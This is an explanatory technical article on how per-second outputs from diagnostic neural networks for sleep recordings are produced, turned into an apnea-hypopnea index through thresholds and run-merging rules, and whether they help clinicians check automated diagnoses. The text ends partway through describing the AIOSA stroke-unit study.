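# Per-second model outputs as an aid for clinicians checking automated diagnoses

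## What is a per-second output, and why would a clinician want one?

A per-second output is a label or score that a diagnostic model assigns to each second, or similarly short step, of a physiological recording. Developers build such models for recordings that last hours or days and that clinicians otherwise read largely by eye, such as a night of sleep, a day of brain activity or a week of heartbeats. These models return a timeline of outputs as well as the single diagnosis that a simpler model would give for the whole recording, and developers often present the timeline as a way for clinicians to check the diagnosis.

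Suppose a patient sleeps for seven hours in a sleep laboratory, wearing a dozen or more sensors. One program reports only moderate sleep apnea, with 18 breathing disturbances per hour. Another reports the same result and also draws a trace, which is a plot of the model's per-second outputs against time, under the recorded signals. The trace has 126 bars, one wherever the model detects a possible pause or weakening in breathing. Each bar is an event, a stretch of recording with a start and an end that counts towards the diagnosis. A doctor who doubts the diagnosis can go to an event, such as one that starts at 02:14:07 and lasts 19 seconds, and look at the airflow herself. With only the first program's report, she would not know which parts of the recording to check.

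### The recordings and the people who read them

The standard test for sleep apnea is polysomnography (PSG), an overnight recording of many signals at once. Almarshad, Al-Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-based deep learning approach for obstructive sleep apnea detection using single-lead ECG*, list the main channels and their purposes. Electrodes on the scalp and chin record brain activity and muscle tone, which a scorer uses to identify the stage of sleep. A heat sensor and a pressure sensor measure airflow. A light sensor estimates blood oxygen, and an electrocardiogram records the heart's rate and rhythm. Belts around the chest and abdomen measure breathing effort, which continues in some kinds of apnea and stops in others.

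A sleep technologist goes through all this and marks it up, which is called scoring, and a doctor then makes the diagnosis from the marks. Choo, Mok and colleagues (2023) describe the routine in *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*. The technologist divides the night into 30-second epochs and labels each one as wake, one of three depths of ordinary sleep, or rapid-eye-movement sleep. The technologist then searches the other channels for drops in oxygen, brief awakenings, pauses in breathing and leg movements. Eight hours of sleep fill around 900 pages.

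Choo and colleagues had research assistants in a Singapore sleep laboratory record the time spent on scoring separately from phone calls and other interruptions. They had expected scoring to take 45 minutes per recording, but the average was about 71. Single tasks can take much of an hour. *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times* reports that scoring by hand took 44.5 minutes for leg movements and 27.5 for brief awakenings. Trained staff are also scarce. *ApneaEye* (Shrivastava, Thacker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 survey in which 43 percent of American sleep laboratories reported significant staffing problems, and an estimate that all of India has about 250 sleep-laboratory beds.

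Electroencephalography (EEG), the scalp recording that forms one part of a PSG, is also used on its own. Neurologists use it mainly to look for seizures, often after a technologist has done an initial review. A routine EEG lasts less than an hour, but monitoring in hospital can go on for days, and at the usual ten seconds per screen, one day fills 8,640 screens. Some seizures in very ill patients cause no visible movement, so people at the bedside can't identify the screens that show them.

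Ambulatory electrocardiography (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through chest electrodes during the patient's daily life, for a day or two with a portable recorder and up to two weeks with an adhesive patch. The heart beats roughly 100,000 times a day. Software and technicians sort the beats, and a cardiologist reviews the result for rhythm disturbances that may last only seconds. As in the other two tests, reading is slow because the events are short, the recording is long, and a reader cannot know that a stretch contains no events without looking at it.

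### From breaths to a diagnosis

The most widely used scoring rules come from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), whose task force set out the current adult definitions in *Rules for scoring respiratory events in sleep* (2012). An apnea is a drop in airflow of at least 90 percent from the level before the event, lasting at least 10 seconds. A hypopnea is a drop of at least 30 percent for at least 10 seconds, accompanied by either a fall in blood oxygen of at least 3 percent or an arousal, which is an abrupt shift in the frequency of brain activity lasting at least three seconds. An apnea is obstructive if the sleeper keeps trying to breathe against a closed airway, and central if the effort to breathe stops along with the airflow.

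These signals usually change in sequence, according to Wang, Bao and colleagues (2025) in *UT-OSANet*. Airflow falls first, oxygen falls after a delay, and an arousal often comes later still, as breathing resumes. The evidence needed to score a stretch of weak breathing as a hypopnea therefore tends to come near the end of the stretch or after it. *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events* points out that the AASM manual sets no limit on how long afterwards this evidence may come. So a correct label for 02:14:07 may depend on something that happened at 02:14:40, whether the scorer is a human or a model.

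The count of events becomes a diagnosis through the apnea-hypopnea index (AHI), the number of apneas and hypopneas per hour of sleep:

$$\text{AHI} = \frac{N_{\text{apnea}} + N_{\text{hypopnea}}}{T_{\text{sleep}}}$$

Here the two N's are the event counts and T is total sleep time in hours. An AHI below 5 is normal, 5 to just under 15 is mild apnea, 15 to just under 30 is moderate, and 30 or above is severe. The invented patient had 126 events in seven hours, which gives an AHI of 18, or moderate apnea. With 22 fewer events, the AHI would be 14.9 and the diagnosis would be mild apnea, so a clinician who doubts a modest share of the bars has reason to doubt the diagnosis.

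The AHI also leaves out how long events last, when they occur and what position the patient is sleeping in. A 10-second apnea and a 60-second apnea each add one to the count. Events spread evenly through the night give the same index as the same number packed into two hours. Sleeping position can make a large difference, as in the 86 patients whom Choo and colleagues analysed, who averaged 39.8 events per hour on their backs and 21.6 in other positions.

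The index also depends on which rule the scorer applied. Berry, Abreu and colleagues, in *A transition to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine–recommended hypopnea definition*, note that the AASM's definition conflicts with that of Medicare, the American public insurance programme, which requires an oxygen fall of at least 4 percent. The AASM moved the 4 percent rule from "acceptable" to "optional" in its *Summary of Updates in Version 3* (2023). In *Role of arousal in diagnosing sleep apnea in atrial fibrillation patients*, a study of 88 people with an irregular heartbeat, 77.3 percent had severe apnea when arousals could qualify a hypopnea, compared with 43.5 percent when only oxygen falls could.

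A model inherits the rule behind its reference scoring, the human annotations that developers use to train or test it. In *Transparent artificial intelligence-enabled interpretable and interactive sleep apnea assessment*, for example, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used annotations based on a rule that required a fall in oxygen and left out arousals. A clinician who uses the AASM rule could notice that the model's trace doesn't mark a hypopnea that ended in an arousal and call this an error, even though the model had followed the rule it was trained on.

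### Four levels of output

Automated systems differ in how finely they divide the night. For the seven-hour patient the possibilities look like this:

| Level | What the model returns | What a clinician can look up |
|---|---|---|
| Per patient | One verdict or one AHI | Nothing within the night |
| Per minute or per epoch | 420 minutes or 840 epochs, each with a label or score | Which minute or half-minute contained disturbed breathing |
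| Per event | 126 entries, each with a start, a duration and a type | Each suspected event |
| Per second | 25,200 labels or scores | Where each marked stretch begins and ends, and, if the program keeps the scores, which unmarked seconds came close |

For years, most research on apnea detection labelled recordings one minute at a time. *AIOSA* (Bernardini, Brunello and colleagues, 2023) tabulates 36 earlier detectors that used heart or oxygen signals. Of these, 24 labelled each minute, five gave only one verdict per patient, and the shortest fixed interval was five seconds. This is partly because many of the detectors relied on a public collection of 70 ECG recordings in which a human scorer had marked each minute as normal or apnea, and a model can't learn finer timing from such labels.

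Minutes are a poor unit for counting events, however. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that counts can be wrong when a model labels fixed lengths of signal, called windows. If three 12-second apneas fall within one 60-second window, a program that counts positive windows counts one event. If a single 40-second apnea straddles the boundary between two windows, the program may count two. Shorter windows split more events and longer ones merge more, so no window length removes both errors.

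Per-event models avoid the problem by predicting events directly. Wang and colleagues' system takes in 250 seconds of signal and returns an onset, a duration and a type for each event it finds. Hu and colleagues' model gives a probability for each 30-second epoch. Per-second models give finer detail. The VOSA model, in *Per-Second, Explainable Obstructive Sleep Apnea Detection from Multimodal Time-Series using Vision Transformer*, labels every second as normal, hypopnea or apnea. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate a probability of disturbed breathing for each second from thermal camera video. The approach also extends to other sleep events. *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers* describes a test of an arousal detector in one-second steps.

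A program can compute coarser outputs from per-second labels, but it can't recover the labels from the coarser outputs. It can turn 25,200 labels into a list of events, and that list into an AHI, if it has rules for joining and discarding seconds and a separate measure of sleep time. An AHI of 18 can't be used to work out whether the model marked an event at 02:14:07.

That difference matters because sleep medicine expects people to review what software has scored. Choo and colleagues assume that experts will review automated scoring. In its 2023 update, the AASM added a recommendation that recording systems be able to display the raw data for review, manual scoring or editing of automated scoring. The trade publication Sleep Review reports that the AASM has since started to certify autoscoring software, including for respiratory events, but certification is based on a set of test recordings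 and doesn't establish that the software scored a particular patient correctly. A doctor who has only the AHI can accept it or have someone score the night again, which takes the 71 minutes that the software was supposed to save. If she also has a trace, she can open the recording at any of 126 places and compare each bar with the signals above it.

### The claim for per-second outputs

Bernardini and colleagues put the case in a sentence that later work has echoed. Their detector, whose journal version appeared in 2021, labels apnea second by second, and they write that this gives physicians fine-grained information, "allowing them to better interpret and validate the results of the model". They say it again beside a figure that plots predicted events against human-scored ones for three patients. (A clinician with a new patient would have the prediction and the raw signals, but no human-scored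 row to compare.)

Almarshad and colleagues, who trained a different model on the same 30 stroke patients, wrote nearly the same thing in 2026, that one-second labels "facilitate the interpretation and validation of the model's results". According to the summary of the VOSA model, systems that report only the AHI sacrifice "clinical detail and transparency". Discussing their 30-second outputs in 2025, Hu and colleagues argued that estimating the AHI without traceable events gives the clinician too little to review.

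"Interpret and validate" covers a lot of ground. There are at least three claims in it, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

The simplest reason to want a per-second output is that it shows where in the recording the model detected an event. A bar at 02:14:07 marks disturbed breathing as starting at about that moment, and anyone can check this against reference scoring. The bar may start fifteen seconds late, cover two apneas as if they were one, or mark a stretch in which the patient was only turning over.

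A stronger reading of "interpret" is that the output shows why the model flagged the event. The detector from Almarshad and colleagues works from the ECG alone. The heart tends to slow and then speed up around an apnea, and a model can learn that pattern without any measurement of breath. A doctor who finds flat airflow under the bar has good grounds to accept the event. But the model never received the airflow signal, so her check doesn't show whether the model responded to the heart-rate pattern, electrical noise or something else in the recording. In addition to per-second labels, VOSA provides attention heatmaps, which colour the input and are meant to indicate which parts weighed most.

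The remaining claim, implied by the word "validate", is that the output makes checking reliable. This is true only if clinicians who have the trace catch more of the model's mistakes than clinicians who don't, or catch as many in less time, and don't approve bars merely because they are there. They must also notice events the model missed, which are unmarked and so look exactly like normal sleep on the trace. Testing this requires experiments in which clinicians read recordings with and without the output, on nights where the experimenter knows what the model got wrong. Comparing labels with reference scoring is not enough, because it doesn't measure how well clinicians check the model's work.

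## How does a model produce a prediction for every second?

Nearly all of these models are neural networks, programs whose internal numbers developers set by training on recordings that humans have already scored. A network can produce a score for each second in three main ways. It can score overlapping windows of the signal and average the results, condense the signal to one short list of numbers per second and score each list, or score every sample of the signal and pool those scores. The method limits how precisely a bar on the clinician's trace can mark where an event starts and ends.

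### Overlapping windows

The simplest method uses an ordinary classifier, which takes in a fixed length of signal, called a window, and returns one score for all of it. A program slides the window along the recording, scores each position, and gives each second the average score of the windows that contain it.

Suppose the windows are 8 seconds long and the program moves them 4 seconds at a time, so that every second falls in two windows. Suppose too that the classifier is ideal, and its score equals the share of the window that a seizure fills. A seizure starts exactly 104 seconds into the recording. The window from 96 to 104 scores 0, the next one scores 0.5, and the one from 104 to 112 scores 1. After averaging, and after smoothing each four-second block with its two neighbours, the scores are:

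| Seconds | 96–100 | 100–104 | 104–108 | 108–112 | 112–116 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoothed score | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the trace switches on at 104 seconds, when the seizure starts. But it would also switch on at 104 if the seizure had started at 103 or 105, because the score can change only every four seconds. Smoothing, which developers add to remove brief false alarms, turns a sudden start into a 16-second climb. It can also erase short events. For a four-second burst from 104 to 108 seconds, the score would peak at 0.5 before smoothing and 0.33 after it, so the trace would stay off.

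The program could still print a value for every second by copying each block's score four times. The output would then have a time step of one second, but its effective resolution, the shortest change in the signal it can show, would be several seconds. A reader can't distinguish the time step from the effective resolution by looking at the plot.

Moving the window one second at a time would remove the four-second blocks, but every score would still blend eight seconds of signal, and the computation would take four times as long. In *SeizureTransformer*, Wu, Zhao and Yener (2025) object to window classifiers because precise start and stop times require heavy overlap, which means processing the same signal repeatedly. Their network scores every sample directly and needed about 4 seconds to process an hour of EEG, while three earlier detectors needed between 40 and 78 seconds.

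### One list of numbers per second

A network can instead shrink the signal to one-second steps and keep them in order. *Sleep Apnea Detection on a Wireless Multimodal Wearable Device Without Oxygen Flow* (Luszczynski, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network, built for a wearable with modules on the chest and a finger. The analysis covered 384 sleep-clinic patients who wore the device during a PSG, so that technicians' marks on the PSG could serve as labels for the wearable's signals.

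The chest module records the heart's electrical activity 512 times a second, and the finger module records the pulse 128 times a second. A program condenses these and the movement signals into features such as blood oxygen, body position and the time a pulse wave takes to travel from heart to finger. The network processes the sequence of features forwards and backwards, so its numbers for each second also include information from earlier and later seconds. From these numbers it computes a raw apnea score for each one-second step. Another part of the network adjusts each score using the neighbouring steps, and a third estimates how many seconds away the nearest normal breathing is. The final score combines the raw score, the adjustment and this estimate.

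This avoids the four-second blocks of the seizure example, but the features can also blur the timing. One feature measures how much the heart signal varied over five seconds, so a sudden change in the signal affects several steps.

### Scoring every sample

The remaining method comes from image analysis, where a type of network called a U-Net labels every pixel of a picture. Perslev, Darkner and colleagues (2019), in *U-Time*, adapted it to label every point of a sleep recording. Suppose a recording lasts τ seconds, the equipment takes S samples per second, and the user wants e labels per second. The number of labels N, and the number of samples i behind each label, are

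$$N = \lfloor \tau \cdot e \rfloor, \qquad i = \frac{S}{e}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For a seven-hour night sampled 100 times a second, one label per 30-second epoch (e = 1/30) gives 840 labels of 3,000 samples each. One label per second (e = 1) gives 25,200 labels of 100 samples each.

U-Time produces the labels in three stages:

1. An encoder runs small filters along the signal and repeatedly shortens the result by keeping only the largest value in each group of neighbours. Four rounds shorten it by factors of 10, 8, 6 and 4, or 1,920 in all, so one step at the bottom of the network stands for 19.2 seconds. Slow patterns that span minutes of signal are only a few steps long at this scale.
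2. A decoder stretches the result back to its original length. At each round it joins on the encoder's output from the same scale, which restores the fine timing that the shortening removed. Every sample now has a score for each sleep stage.
3. A segment classifier averages the sample scores over each stretch of i samples and re-weights the averages to choose a stage.

If $z_{t,k}$ is the score of stage k at sample t, the average for the n-th stretch is

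$$\bar{z}_{n,k} = \frac{1}{i} \sum_{t=(n-1)i+1}^{n i} z_{t,k}$$

U-Time needs this averaging because its training data has only one human label per epoch. Wu and colleagues could leave it out because people who annotate seizures mark where each one starts and stops, so each of the 15,360 samples in a one-minute window of EEG has its own label.

### Fine output from 30-second labels

The averaging step also lets a network that has learned only from coarse labels produce fine output. In *U-Sleep*, Perslev, Darkner and colleagues (2021) trained a deeper version of U-Time in a project that covered 15,660 people. During training, the network scored 128 samples per second, averaged the 3,840 scores in each epoch, and compared the result with the human label. After training, a user can shorten the averaging window to one second, or even a single sample, to get up to 128 stage labels per second.

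However, training constrains only the average of the scores in each epoch. If a patient wakes for 10 seconds within an epoch, the network does equally well in training whether its high wake scores fall on those 10 seconds or on others. Perslev and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling the scores within an epoch would not change the average. They still expect the scores to match the right seconds, because epoch boundaries are largely arbitrary and the network has to produce good averages wherever the boundaries fall. This argument is reasonable but needs testing.

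The researchers tested U-Sleep's more frequent labels indirectly. For 25 healthy people and 55 patients with sleep apnea, they counted rapid changes of stage in U-Sleep's output and trained a second program to tell the groups apart from the counts. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.60 with two stage labels a minute and 0.94 with 1,280 a minute. The more frequent output therefore contains information that the 30-second output lacks, but its labels may still not be right second by second. At 1,280 labels a minute, the stage could change 21 times a second, far faster than a human scorer would recognize as changes of sleep stage, and flickering between labels could separate the groups just as well as correct timing. The patients and the healthy people also came from separate datasets, so differences in recording may have helped the program tell them apart.

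Grieger, Raskob and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *AnySleep*, using a related network that can also produce up to 128 labels a second. They had trained and validated it on more than 20,000 nights. They compared its wake labels with arousals that experts had marked. At 30-second steps, only 7.7 percent of arousal time overlapped with a wake label. The overlap rose to 57.7 percent at steps of about 2 seconds, then fell to 53.1 percent at 0.05 seconds. For detecting arousals, the network's effective resolution is therefore around two seconds, although its smallest time step is 0.008 seconds. A simple rule for picking out arousals worked best on steps of 2 to 8 seconds, but still found only about half of them. Grieger and colleagues call the absolute accuracy of the fine output uncertain, and note that U-Sleep performs worse against experts who score in 5-second steps.

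### Staging sleep without a brain recording

*Optimising Sleep Stage Detection Using a Minimal Non‐EEG Physiological Signal Set* (Serrano Alarcón, Gaiduk and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that stages sleep every second from heart rate, blood oxygen and abdominal breathing. In a July 2026 report on the paper for the news site PsyPost, *Artificial intelligence accurately charts sleep stages without intrusive brain sensors*, Petrova (2026) writes that brief arousals hidden by 30-second averaging become "clearly visible" on a per-second timeline. The paper itself suggests only that the output may make arousals easier to see, and does not test this.

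The model is a U-Net that takes in eight hours of the three signals at one sample per second, a grid of 3 by 28,800 numbers, and returns a sleep stage for each second. Serrano Alarcón and colleagues used recordings from 855 people, keeping 86 for testing, and also tested the model on 931 people from another study. With four stages (wake, light, deep and rapid-eye-movement sleep), it classified 71 percent of seconds correctly in the first test group and 66 percent in the second.

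The paper reports 65 percent and 68 percent with five stages, which Petrova presents as an improvement on new patients. The 68 percent looks like an error, because the paper's stage-by-stage results for the same patients work out at about 60 percent. The model did worst on N1, the lightest sleep. In the first group, only 11 percent of the seconds it labelled N1 were N1.

The training labels give a more basic reason to doubt that this model shows arousals. Human scorers had staged both sets of recordings in 30-second epochs, so every second of an epoch carries the same label. If a sleeper stirs for five seconds in an epoch scored as light sleep, those five seconds are still labelled light sleep. Training on a copied label at every second therefore penalises the model for marking the arousal, whereas U-Sleep's training allows a brief wake score as long as the average over the epoch is correct.

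Another option is to make better labels. *Rethinking PPG-based Sleep Staging* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that converts 30-second labels into per-second ones using photoplethysmography (PPG), the optical pulse signal that smartwatches record. First, a statistical model finds the most plausible sequence of stages, given how long each stage usually lasts. At each second, it gives the human label nine times the weight of any other stage, but strong evidence in the pulse signal can outweigh this. The program then searches up to 15 seconds either side of each change of stage for the moment when the pulse features shift most sharply.

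These labels come partly from the same signal that the models are later trained to read, so they need an outside check. On separate recordings in which physicians had marked the stage boundaries to the second, the labels agreed with the physicians' markings with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on the new labels also raised the accuracy of ordinary 30-second staging by 3.7 to 5.7 percentage points across four networks. Still, the program places each boundary by comparing the 10 seconds before it with the 10 seconds after, so it has difficulty finding stages that last only a few seconds.

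### ApneaEye, a worked example

The thermal-camera system from Shrivastava and colleagues combines all three methods. A low-cost camera at the foot of the bed records heat 25 times a second. Air around the nostrils cools when the sleeper inhales and warms when they exhale. One program finds the face and then the nostrils, which fill a box of only about 9 by 6 pixels, and another tracks chest movement. Together they produce three signals: the temperature of the six pixels that vary most with breathing, an estimate of the size of each breath, and chest motion.

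Sleepers turn over and pull up blankets, which can hide their nostrils. The nostrils were visible for 75 percent of sleep time overall, but only 54 percent when patients lay on their right side. Each signal therefore has a companion channel that holds 1 where the measurement is valid and 0 where it is missing. The program fills a missing nostril signal with zeros, so without this channel the network could not distinguish missing data from breathing that has stopped. The channel also lets the network rely on chest motion while the face is hidden.

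The signals enter the network at 10 samples per second, and its first layers condense them into one list of numbers per second. A U-Net with 2.3 million parameters then produces two scores for each second, one for normal breathing and one for a respiratory event. The program runs the network on 10-minute windows that overlap by five minutes and averages the results, which gives one probability per second for the whole night.

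Shrivastava and colleagues tested the system on 261 patients, scoring each with a version of the network that had not trained on that patient. Its AHI estimates were off by 9.7 events per hour on average, compared with 11.5 when the network had only chest motion. Adding the blood-oxygen signal from the PSG cut the error to 6.8. The same network had an error of 6.9 with the PSG's own airflow, effort and oxygen sensors, so once oxygen is available, using the camera in place of the other sensors loses little or no accuracy. Oxygen probably helps so much because the reference scoring counted a hypopnea only if oxygen fell by at least 3 percent, which a camera can't measure.

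The average error was 9.7, but individual errors varied widely. Without oximetry, 95 percent of the differences from the PSG lay between 25.8 events per hour too low and 25.5 too high. A difference of 25 separates the top of the normal range from the start of severe apnea. The system also missed 36 percent of respiratory events, yet its AHI was only 0.2 too low on average, so false events must have roughly offset the missed ones. A clinician could therefore find many of the individual bars wrong even when the total is about right.

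The one-second time step overstates the precision of the timing here as well. Each value of the breath-size signal draws on about six seconds of video on either side, and the signal's training target was an average over five seconds. A sudden stop in airflow is therefore already smoothed out in the signal the U-Net receives.

### Why one second's score depends on distant signal

Some of this blur arises because developers give the network signal from before and after each second. A network that took in one second at a time could not apply the scoring rules, which depend on the breathing before an event, how long the event lasts and often a fall in oxygen or an arousal near its end.

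Perslev and colleagues estimated that each U-Sleep label responds to changes in the signal up to 6.75 minutes before and after it. The amount of signal a model takes in at once doesn't reliably indicate this range. The model from Serrano Alarcón and colleagues takes in eight hours, but its best version shortens the signal only twice and uses filters 13 or 15 steps wide, so each label probably depends on a few minutes of signal at most.

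Scores are less reliable near the edge of a window, where the model has little signal on one side. In ApneaEye, a second near the end of one 10-minute window lies near the middle of the next, so the average always includes a score with ample signal on both sides, except at the very start and end of the recording. *ApneaWhisper* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which detects apnea from bedroom sound, instead cuts each night into 20-second clips that don't overlap and labels every 10 milliseconds within them. A 15-second apnea that starts at a random moment has a three-in-four chance of crossing the edge of a clip, in which case the network has to judge each part without the other. The system correctly labelled 69 percent of its 10-millisecond steps as apnea or normal breathing. Its time step is a hundredth of ApneaEye's, but it judges each step from far less signal.

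A doctor checking the bar at 02:14:07 may not find its cause in the signal directly above it. The score may have risen because oxygen fell half a minute later, or because a sensor came loose around that time. Rerunning the model on a short stretch of the recording is not a reliable check, because the cut removes the surrounding signal. Perslev and colleagues warn that U-Sleep may do worse on inputs shorter than 17.5 minutes.

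## How do per-second predictions become a diagnosis that can be traced back?

A network that has scored every second of a seven-hour night has produced 25,200 numbers, but the clinician's report needs a single AHI. A program turns the scores into an AHI by applying a few fixed rules, which developers call post-processing. For sleep apnea, a typical chain has five steps:

1. Apply a threshold. A second counts as disturbed breathing if its score is above a set value.
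2. Group consecutive disturbed seconds into runs.
3. Merge neighbouring runs if the gap between them is very short.
4. Discard runs shorter than 10 seconds, the AASM's minimum for an apnea or hypopnea.
5. Count the remaining runs as events, divide by the hours of sleep, and look up the severity class.

If run j lasts from second $s_j$ to second $e_j$ after merging, and T is the number of hours of sleep, then

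$$\text{AHI} = \frac{\#\{\, j : e_j - s_j \ge 10 \,\}}{T}$$

where # means "the number of".

Everything after the scores is arithmetic that a clinician could do by hand. She could also work backwards from the AHI to the events and find each one in the recording. If she looks at the signal and rejects some of the 126 events, she can recalculate the AHI herself. This traceability is the strongest sense in which per-second outputs are interpretable, although how the network produced the scores may remain unexplained.

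Some systems assign a severity class without counting events. The one in *EfficientNet-based machine learning architecture for sleep apnea identification in clinical single-lead ECG* assigns the class directly from features that a network extracts, because its developers were worried about miscounting events. This avoids miscounts, but a clinician who disagrees with the class can't trace it back to individual events and reject the wrong ones.

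### Where the threshold comes from

Thresholds vary between systems. Bernardini and colleagues use 0.5875, while the home-testing system in *Towards automatic home-based sleep apnea estimation using deep learning* scores 30-second windows and uses 0.79. Shrivastava and colleagues picked a new threshold each time they trained their thermal-camera network, because the best value changed between runs even on the same patients. A score of 0.7 would count as disturbed breathing in Bernardini's system but as normal breathing in the home-testing system, so a reader can interpret a score only by comparing it with the threshold of the system that produced it.

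The threshold can also change during the night. *Apnea-hypopnea index estimation using overnight chest-wall accelerometry* (Schipper, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a motion sensor worn on the chest, from which a network estimates the probability of disturbed breathing twice a second. Breathing disturbances show up more clearly in heart rate and chest movement in some sleep stages than in others, so the program uses a different threshold for each stage. One peak on the trace can therefore be counted as an event while another of the same height is ignored, and a reader who can't see the estimated sleep stage can't tell why.

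A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more missed events. *Clinical implementation of a neonatal seizure detection algorithm* reports that a detector for newborns caught half of the seizures at a threshold of 0.65, with at most one false alarm every 10 hours, and 30 percent at 0.95, with at most one every 100 hours. The right balance depends on how much a missed event would harm the patient. This is a clinical judgement, but developers usually make it before the clinician sees the trace.

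### How a two-second gap can change a diagnosis

Suppose the scores stay above the threshold for 8 seconds, dip below it for 2, and then rise above it for another 9. Without merging, the program discards both runs because each is shorter than 10 seconds. If it merges runs separated by gaps of up to 2 seconds, it has one run of 8 + 2 + 9 = 19 seconds, which counts as an event.

Suppose this happens 40 times to a patient who sleeps for 8 hours and has 24 other, undisputed events. Using the same network scores, the AHI without merging is 24 / 8 = 3, and the patient doesn't have sleep apnea. With merging, it is 64 / 8 = 8, and the patient has mild sleep apnea.

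Merging can also lower the count, if the runs are long enough to survive by themselves:

| Runs above the threshold | Without merging | With gaps of up to 2 seconds merged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds, gap of 2, then 9 seconds | No event | One event of 19 seconds |
| 12 seconds, gap of 2, then 12 seconds | Two events | One event of 26 seconds |

Developers use different rules for merging runs. Shrivastava and colleagues merge runs that are no more than 1 second apart, so their program would discard the 8-second and 9-second pair. Bernardini and colleagues don't merge runs. *Estimating Respiratory Effort from Nocturnal Breathing Sounds for Obstructive Sleep Apnoea Screening* (2025) describes a program that merges events "occurring in close succession" before it calculates the AHI. Developers can't use the AASM's definitions to choose between these rules, because the definitions cover changes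 in airflow but not gaps in a network's scores.

The steps also affect one another. If both seconds in the gap score 0.55, a threshold of 0.5875 leaves the gap open, while a threshold of 0.5 closes it and produces the 19-second event without any merging. A program that discards short runs before it merges will never join the pair, whatever its merging rule.

These rules matter most when a network tends to break up events. *Sleep Sound Event Detection Powered by Learnable Multi-Resolution Adaptive Line Enhancer* (2026) shows an example recording in which a standard audio network split single events into several fragments. A program that counts every fragment of 10 seconds or more will overstate the AHI, and one that drops shorter fragments may miss the event. Luszczynski and colleagues use one index to measure how often a model splits events and another to measure how often it merges them.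 They also calculate their event-level results twice. The stricter version matches each true event with only one predicted event, so extra fragments count as errors, while the more lenient version accepts several fragments as a match.

Shrivastava and colleagues split any run longer than 120 seconds at points where the score is low, presumably because a run that long is more likely to be several events than one.

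Even models that predict whole events need some post-processing. The network from Wang and colleagues can output several overlapping predictions for the same apnea, and the program deletes those that overlap heavily with a more probable one.

A bar on the trace therefore doesn't show a clinician exactly what the network scored. A 19-second bar may include 2 seconds that the network scored as normal, and an unmarked stretch may include 17 seconds that it scored as disturbed.

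### Hours of sleep and severity classes

The AHI also depends on the hours of sleep, which the bars don't show. Suppose the patient with 126 events slept for seven hours of a nine-hour recording. Dividing by sleep time gives an AHI of 18, or moderate apnea, while dividing by recording time gives 14, or mild apnea. A clinician could therefore agree with all 126 bars and still report the wrong severity.

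Programs that can't measure sleep often divide the number of events by recording time, as in *Sleep Sound Event Detection Powered by Learnable Multi-Resolution Adaptive Line Enhancer*. Others estimate sleep time. Shrivastava and colleagues estimated it from the patient's movements on thermal video, with an average error of 47 minutes. The average AHI error was 9.8 events per hour with either the video estimate or the PSG's sleep time, because mistakes in detecting events had a much larger effect than errors in sleep time. After they added the PSG's oxygen signal, event detection improved and sleep time mattered more. The program then put 70.9 percent of patients in the right severity class with the PSG's sleep time and 66.7 percent with the video estimate.

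The last step, converting the AHI to a severity class, can turn a small error near a boundary into a wrong class while hiding much larger errors elsewhere. One extra event can raise a patient's AHI from 14.9 to 15 and change the class, yet a model can miss more than half the events in a patient with a true AHI of 73 and still classify the patient as severe. Schipper and colleagues give patients near a boundary both neighbouring labels and count either as correct. This is a fair way to allow for uncertainty in the reference scoring, but it produces better figures than strict classes would, so the results aren't comparable with those from studies that used strict classes.

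Even models that find most events often make errors large enough to change the severity class. The model in *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations* found 83 percent of respiratory events, and 81 percent of the events it marked were real. Its AHI for an individual could still be about 15 too high or too low, the full width of the moderate class.

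### Why positive minutes are a poor substitute for events

Systems that label whole minutes often count positive minutes instead of building events. *Clinical-level screening of sleep apnea syndrome with single-lead ECG alone is achievable*, for example, defines the AHI as the number of positive segments per hour of recording. This method counts several events in the same segment as one, and counts an event that spans two segments twice. Which error is larger depends on how severe the patient's apnea is.

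Assume that a window counts as positive if any part of an event falls inside it. An event that lasts d seconds and starts at a random moment will touch, on average,

$$1 + \frac{d}{W}$$

windows of W seconds each. A 25-second apnea therefore touches 1.42 one-minute windows on average. A patient with four well-separated apneas of this length per hour has an AHI of 4, which is normal, but has 5.7 positive minutes per hour, which would count as mild apnea. A patient who has one every 40 seconds has a true AHI of 90. Every minute of that patient's night is positive, so the count is 60, and it can't go any higher because an hour has only 60 minutes.

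Counting minutes thus tends to overstate mild disease and understate severe disease. Sleep clinics do see patients whose disease is severe enough to be understated. In the group that Shrivastava and colleagues studied, the highest AHI was 113, and they show one minute of a patient's recording in which physicians scored three separate events.

Shorter windows raise the ceiling, but with 10-second windows the same 25-second apnea would touch 3.5 windows on average. In *EfficientNet-based machine learning architecture for sleep apnea identification in clinical single-lead ECG*, overlapping the windows raised the chance that an apnea fitted completely inside one from 54 to 89.2 percent. That helps a network recognise the apnea, but it makes the counting even worse because the same apnea now appears in several windows.

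Labeling where events begin partly solves this problem. *MM-Net* (Suva, Abha and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on PSGs from 99 stroke patients to predict whether a breathing event starts in each 30-second epoch. Each event has only one start, so it can't be counted twice. But two short events that start in the same epoch look like one, and the clinician knows only which half-minute to search.

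### AIOSA, from heartbeat to severity class

Bernardini and colleagues tested the whole chain on difficult patients with a system called AIOSA. Severe sleep apnea is common after a stroke and is associated with higher mortality and worse recovery, but a PSG is hard to do in a stroke unit because the patients are very ill and the surrounding equipment interferes with the signals. The researchers wanted to detect apnea from two signals that bedside monitors already record, the ECG and blood oxygen.

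The researchers recruited 30 people admitted to the stroke unit at Udine University Hospital in Italy with a suspected stroke or similar event. Unlike most earlier researchers, they accepted patients with heart disease, an irregular heartbeat, obesity or diabetes. Each patient spent one night connected to the usual monitor and a portable sleep recorder, which measured airflow and breathing movements. Physicians marked the start and end of every event on the sleep recording, and these marks became the per-second labels for the monitor's signals. The two devices' clocks were not synchronized, so the researchers aligned the recordings by matching the heart rates on the two devices.

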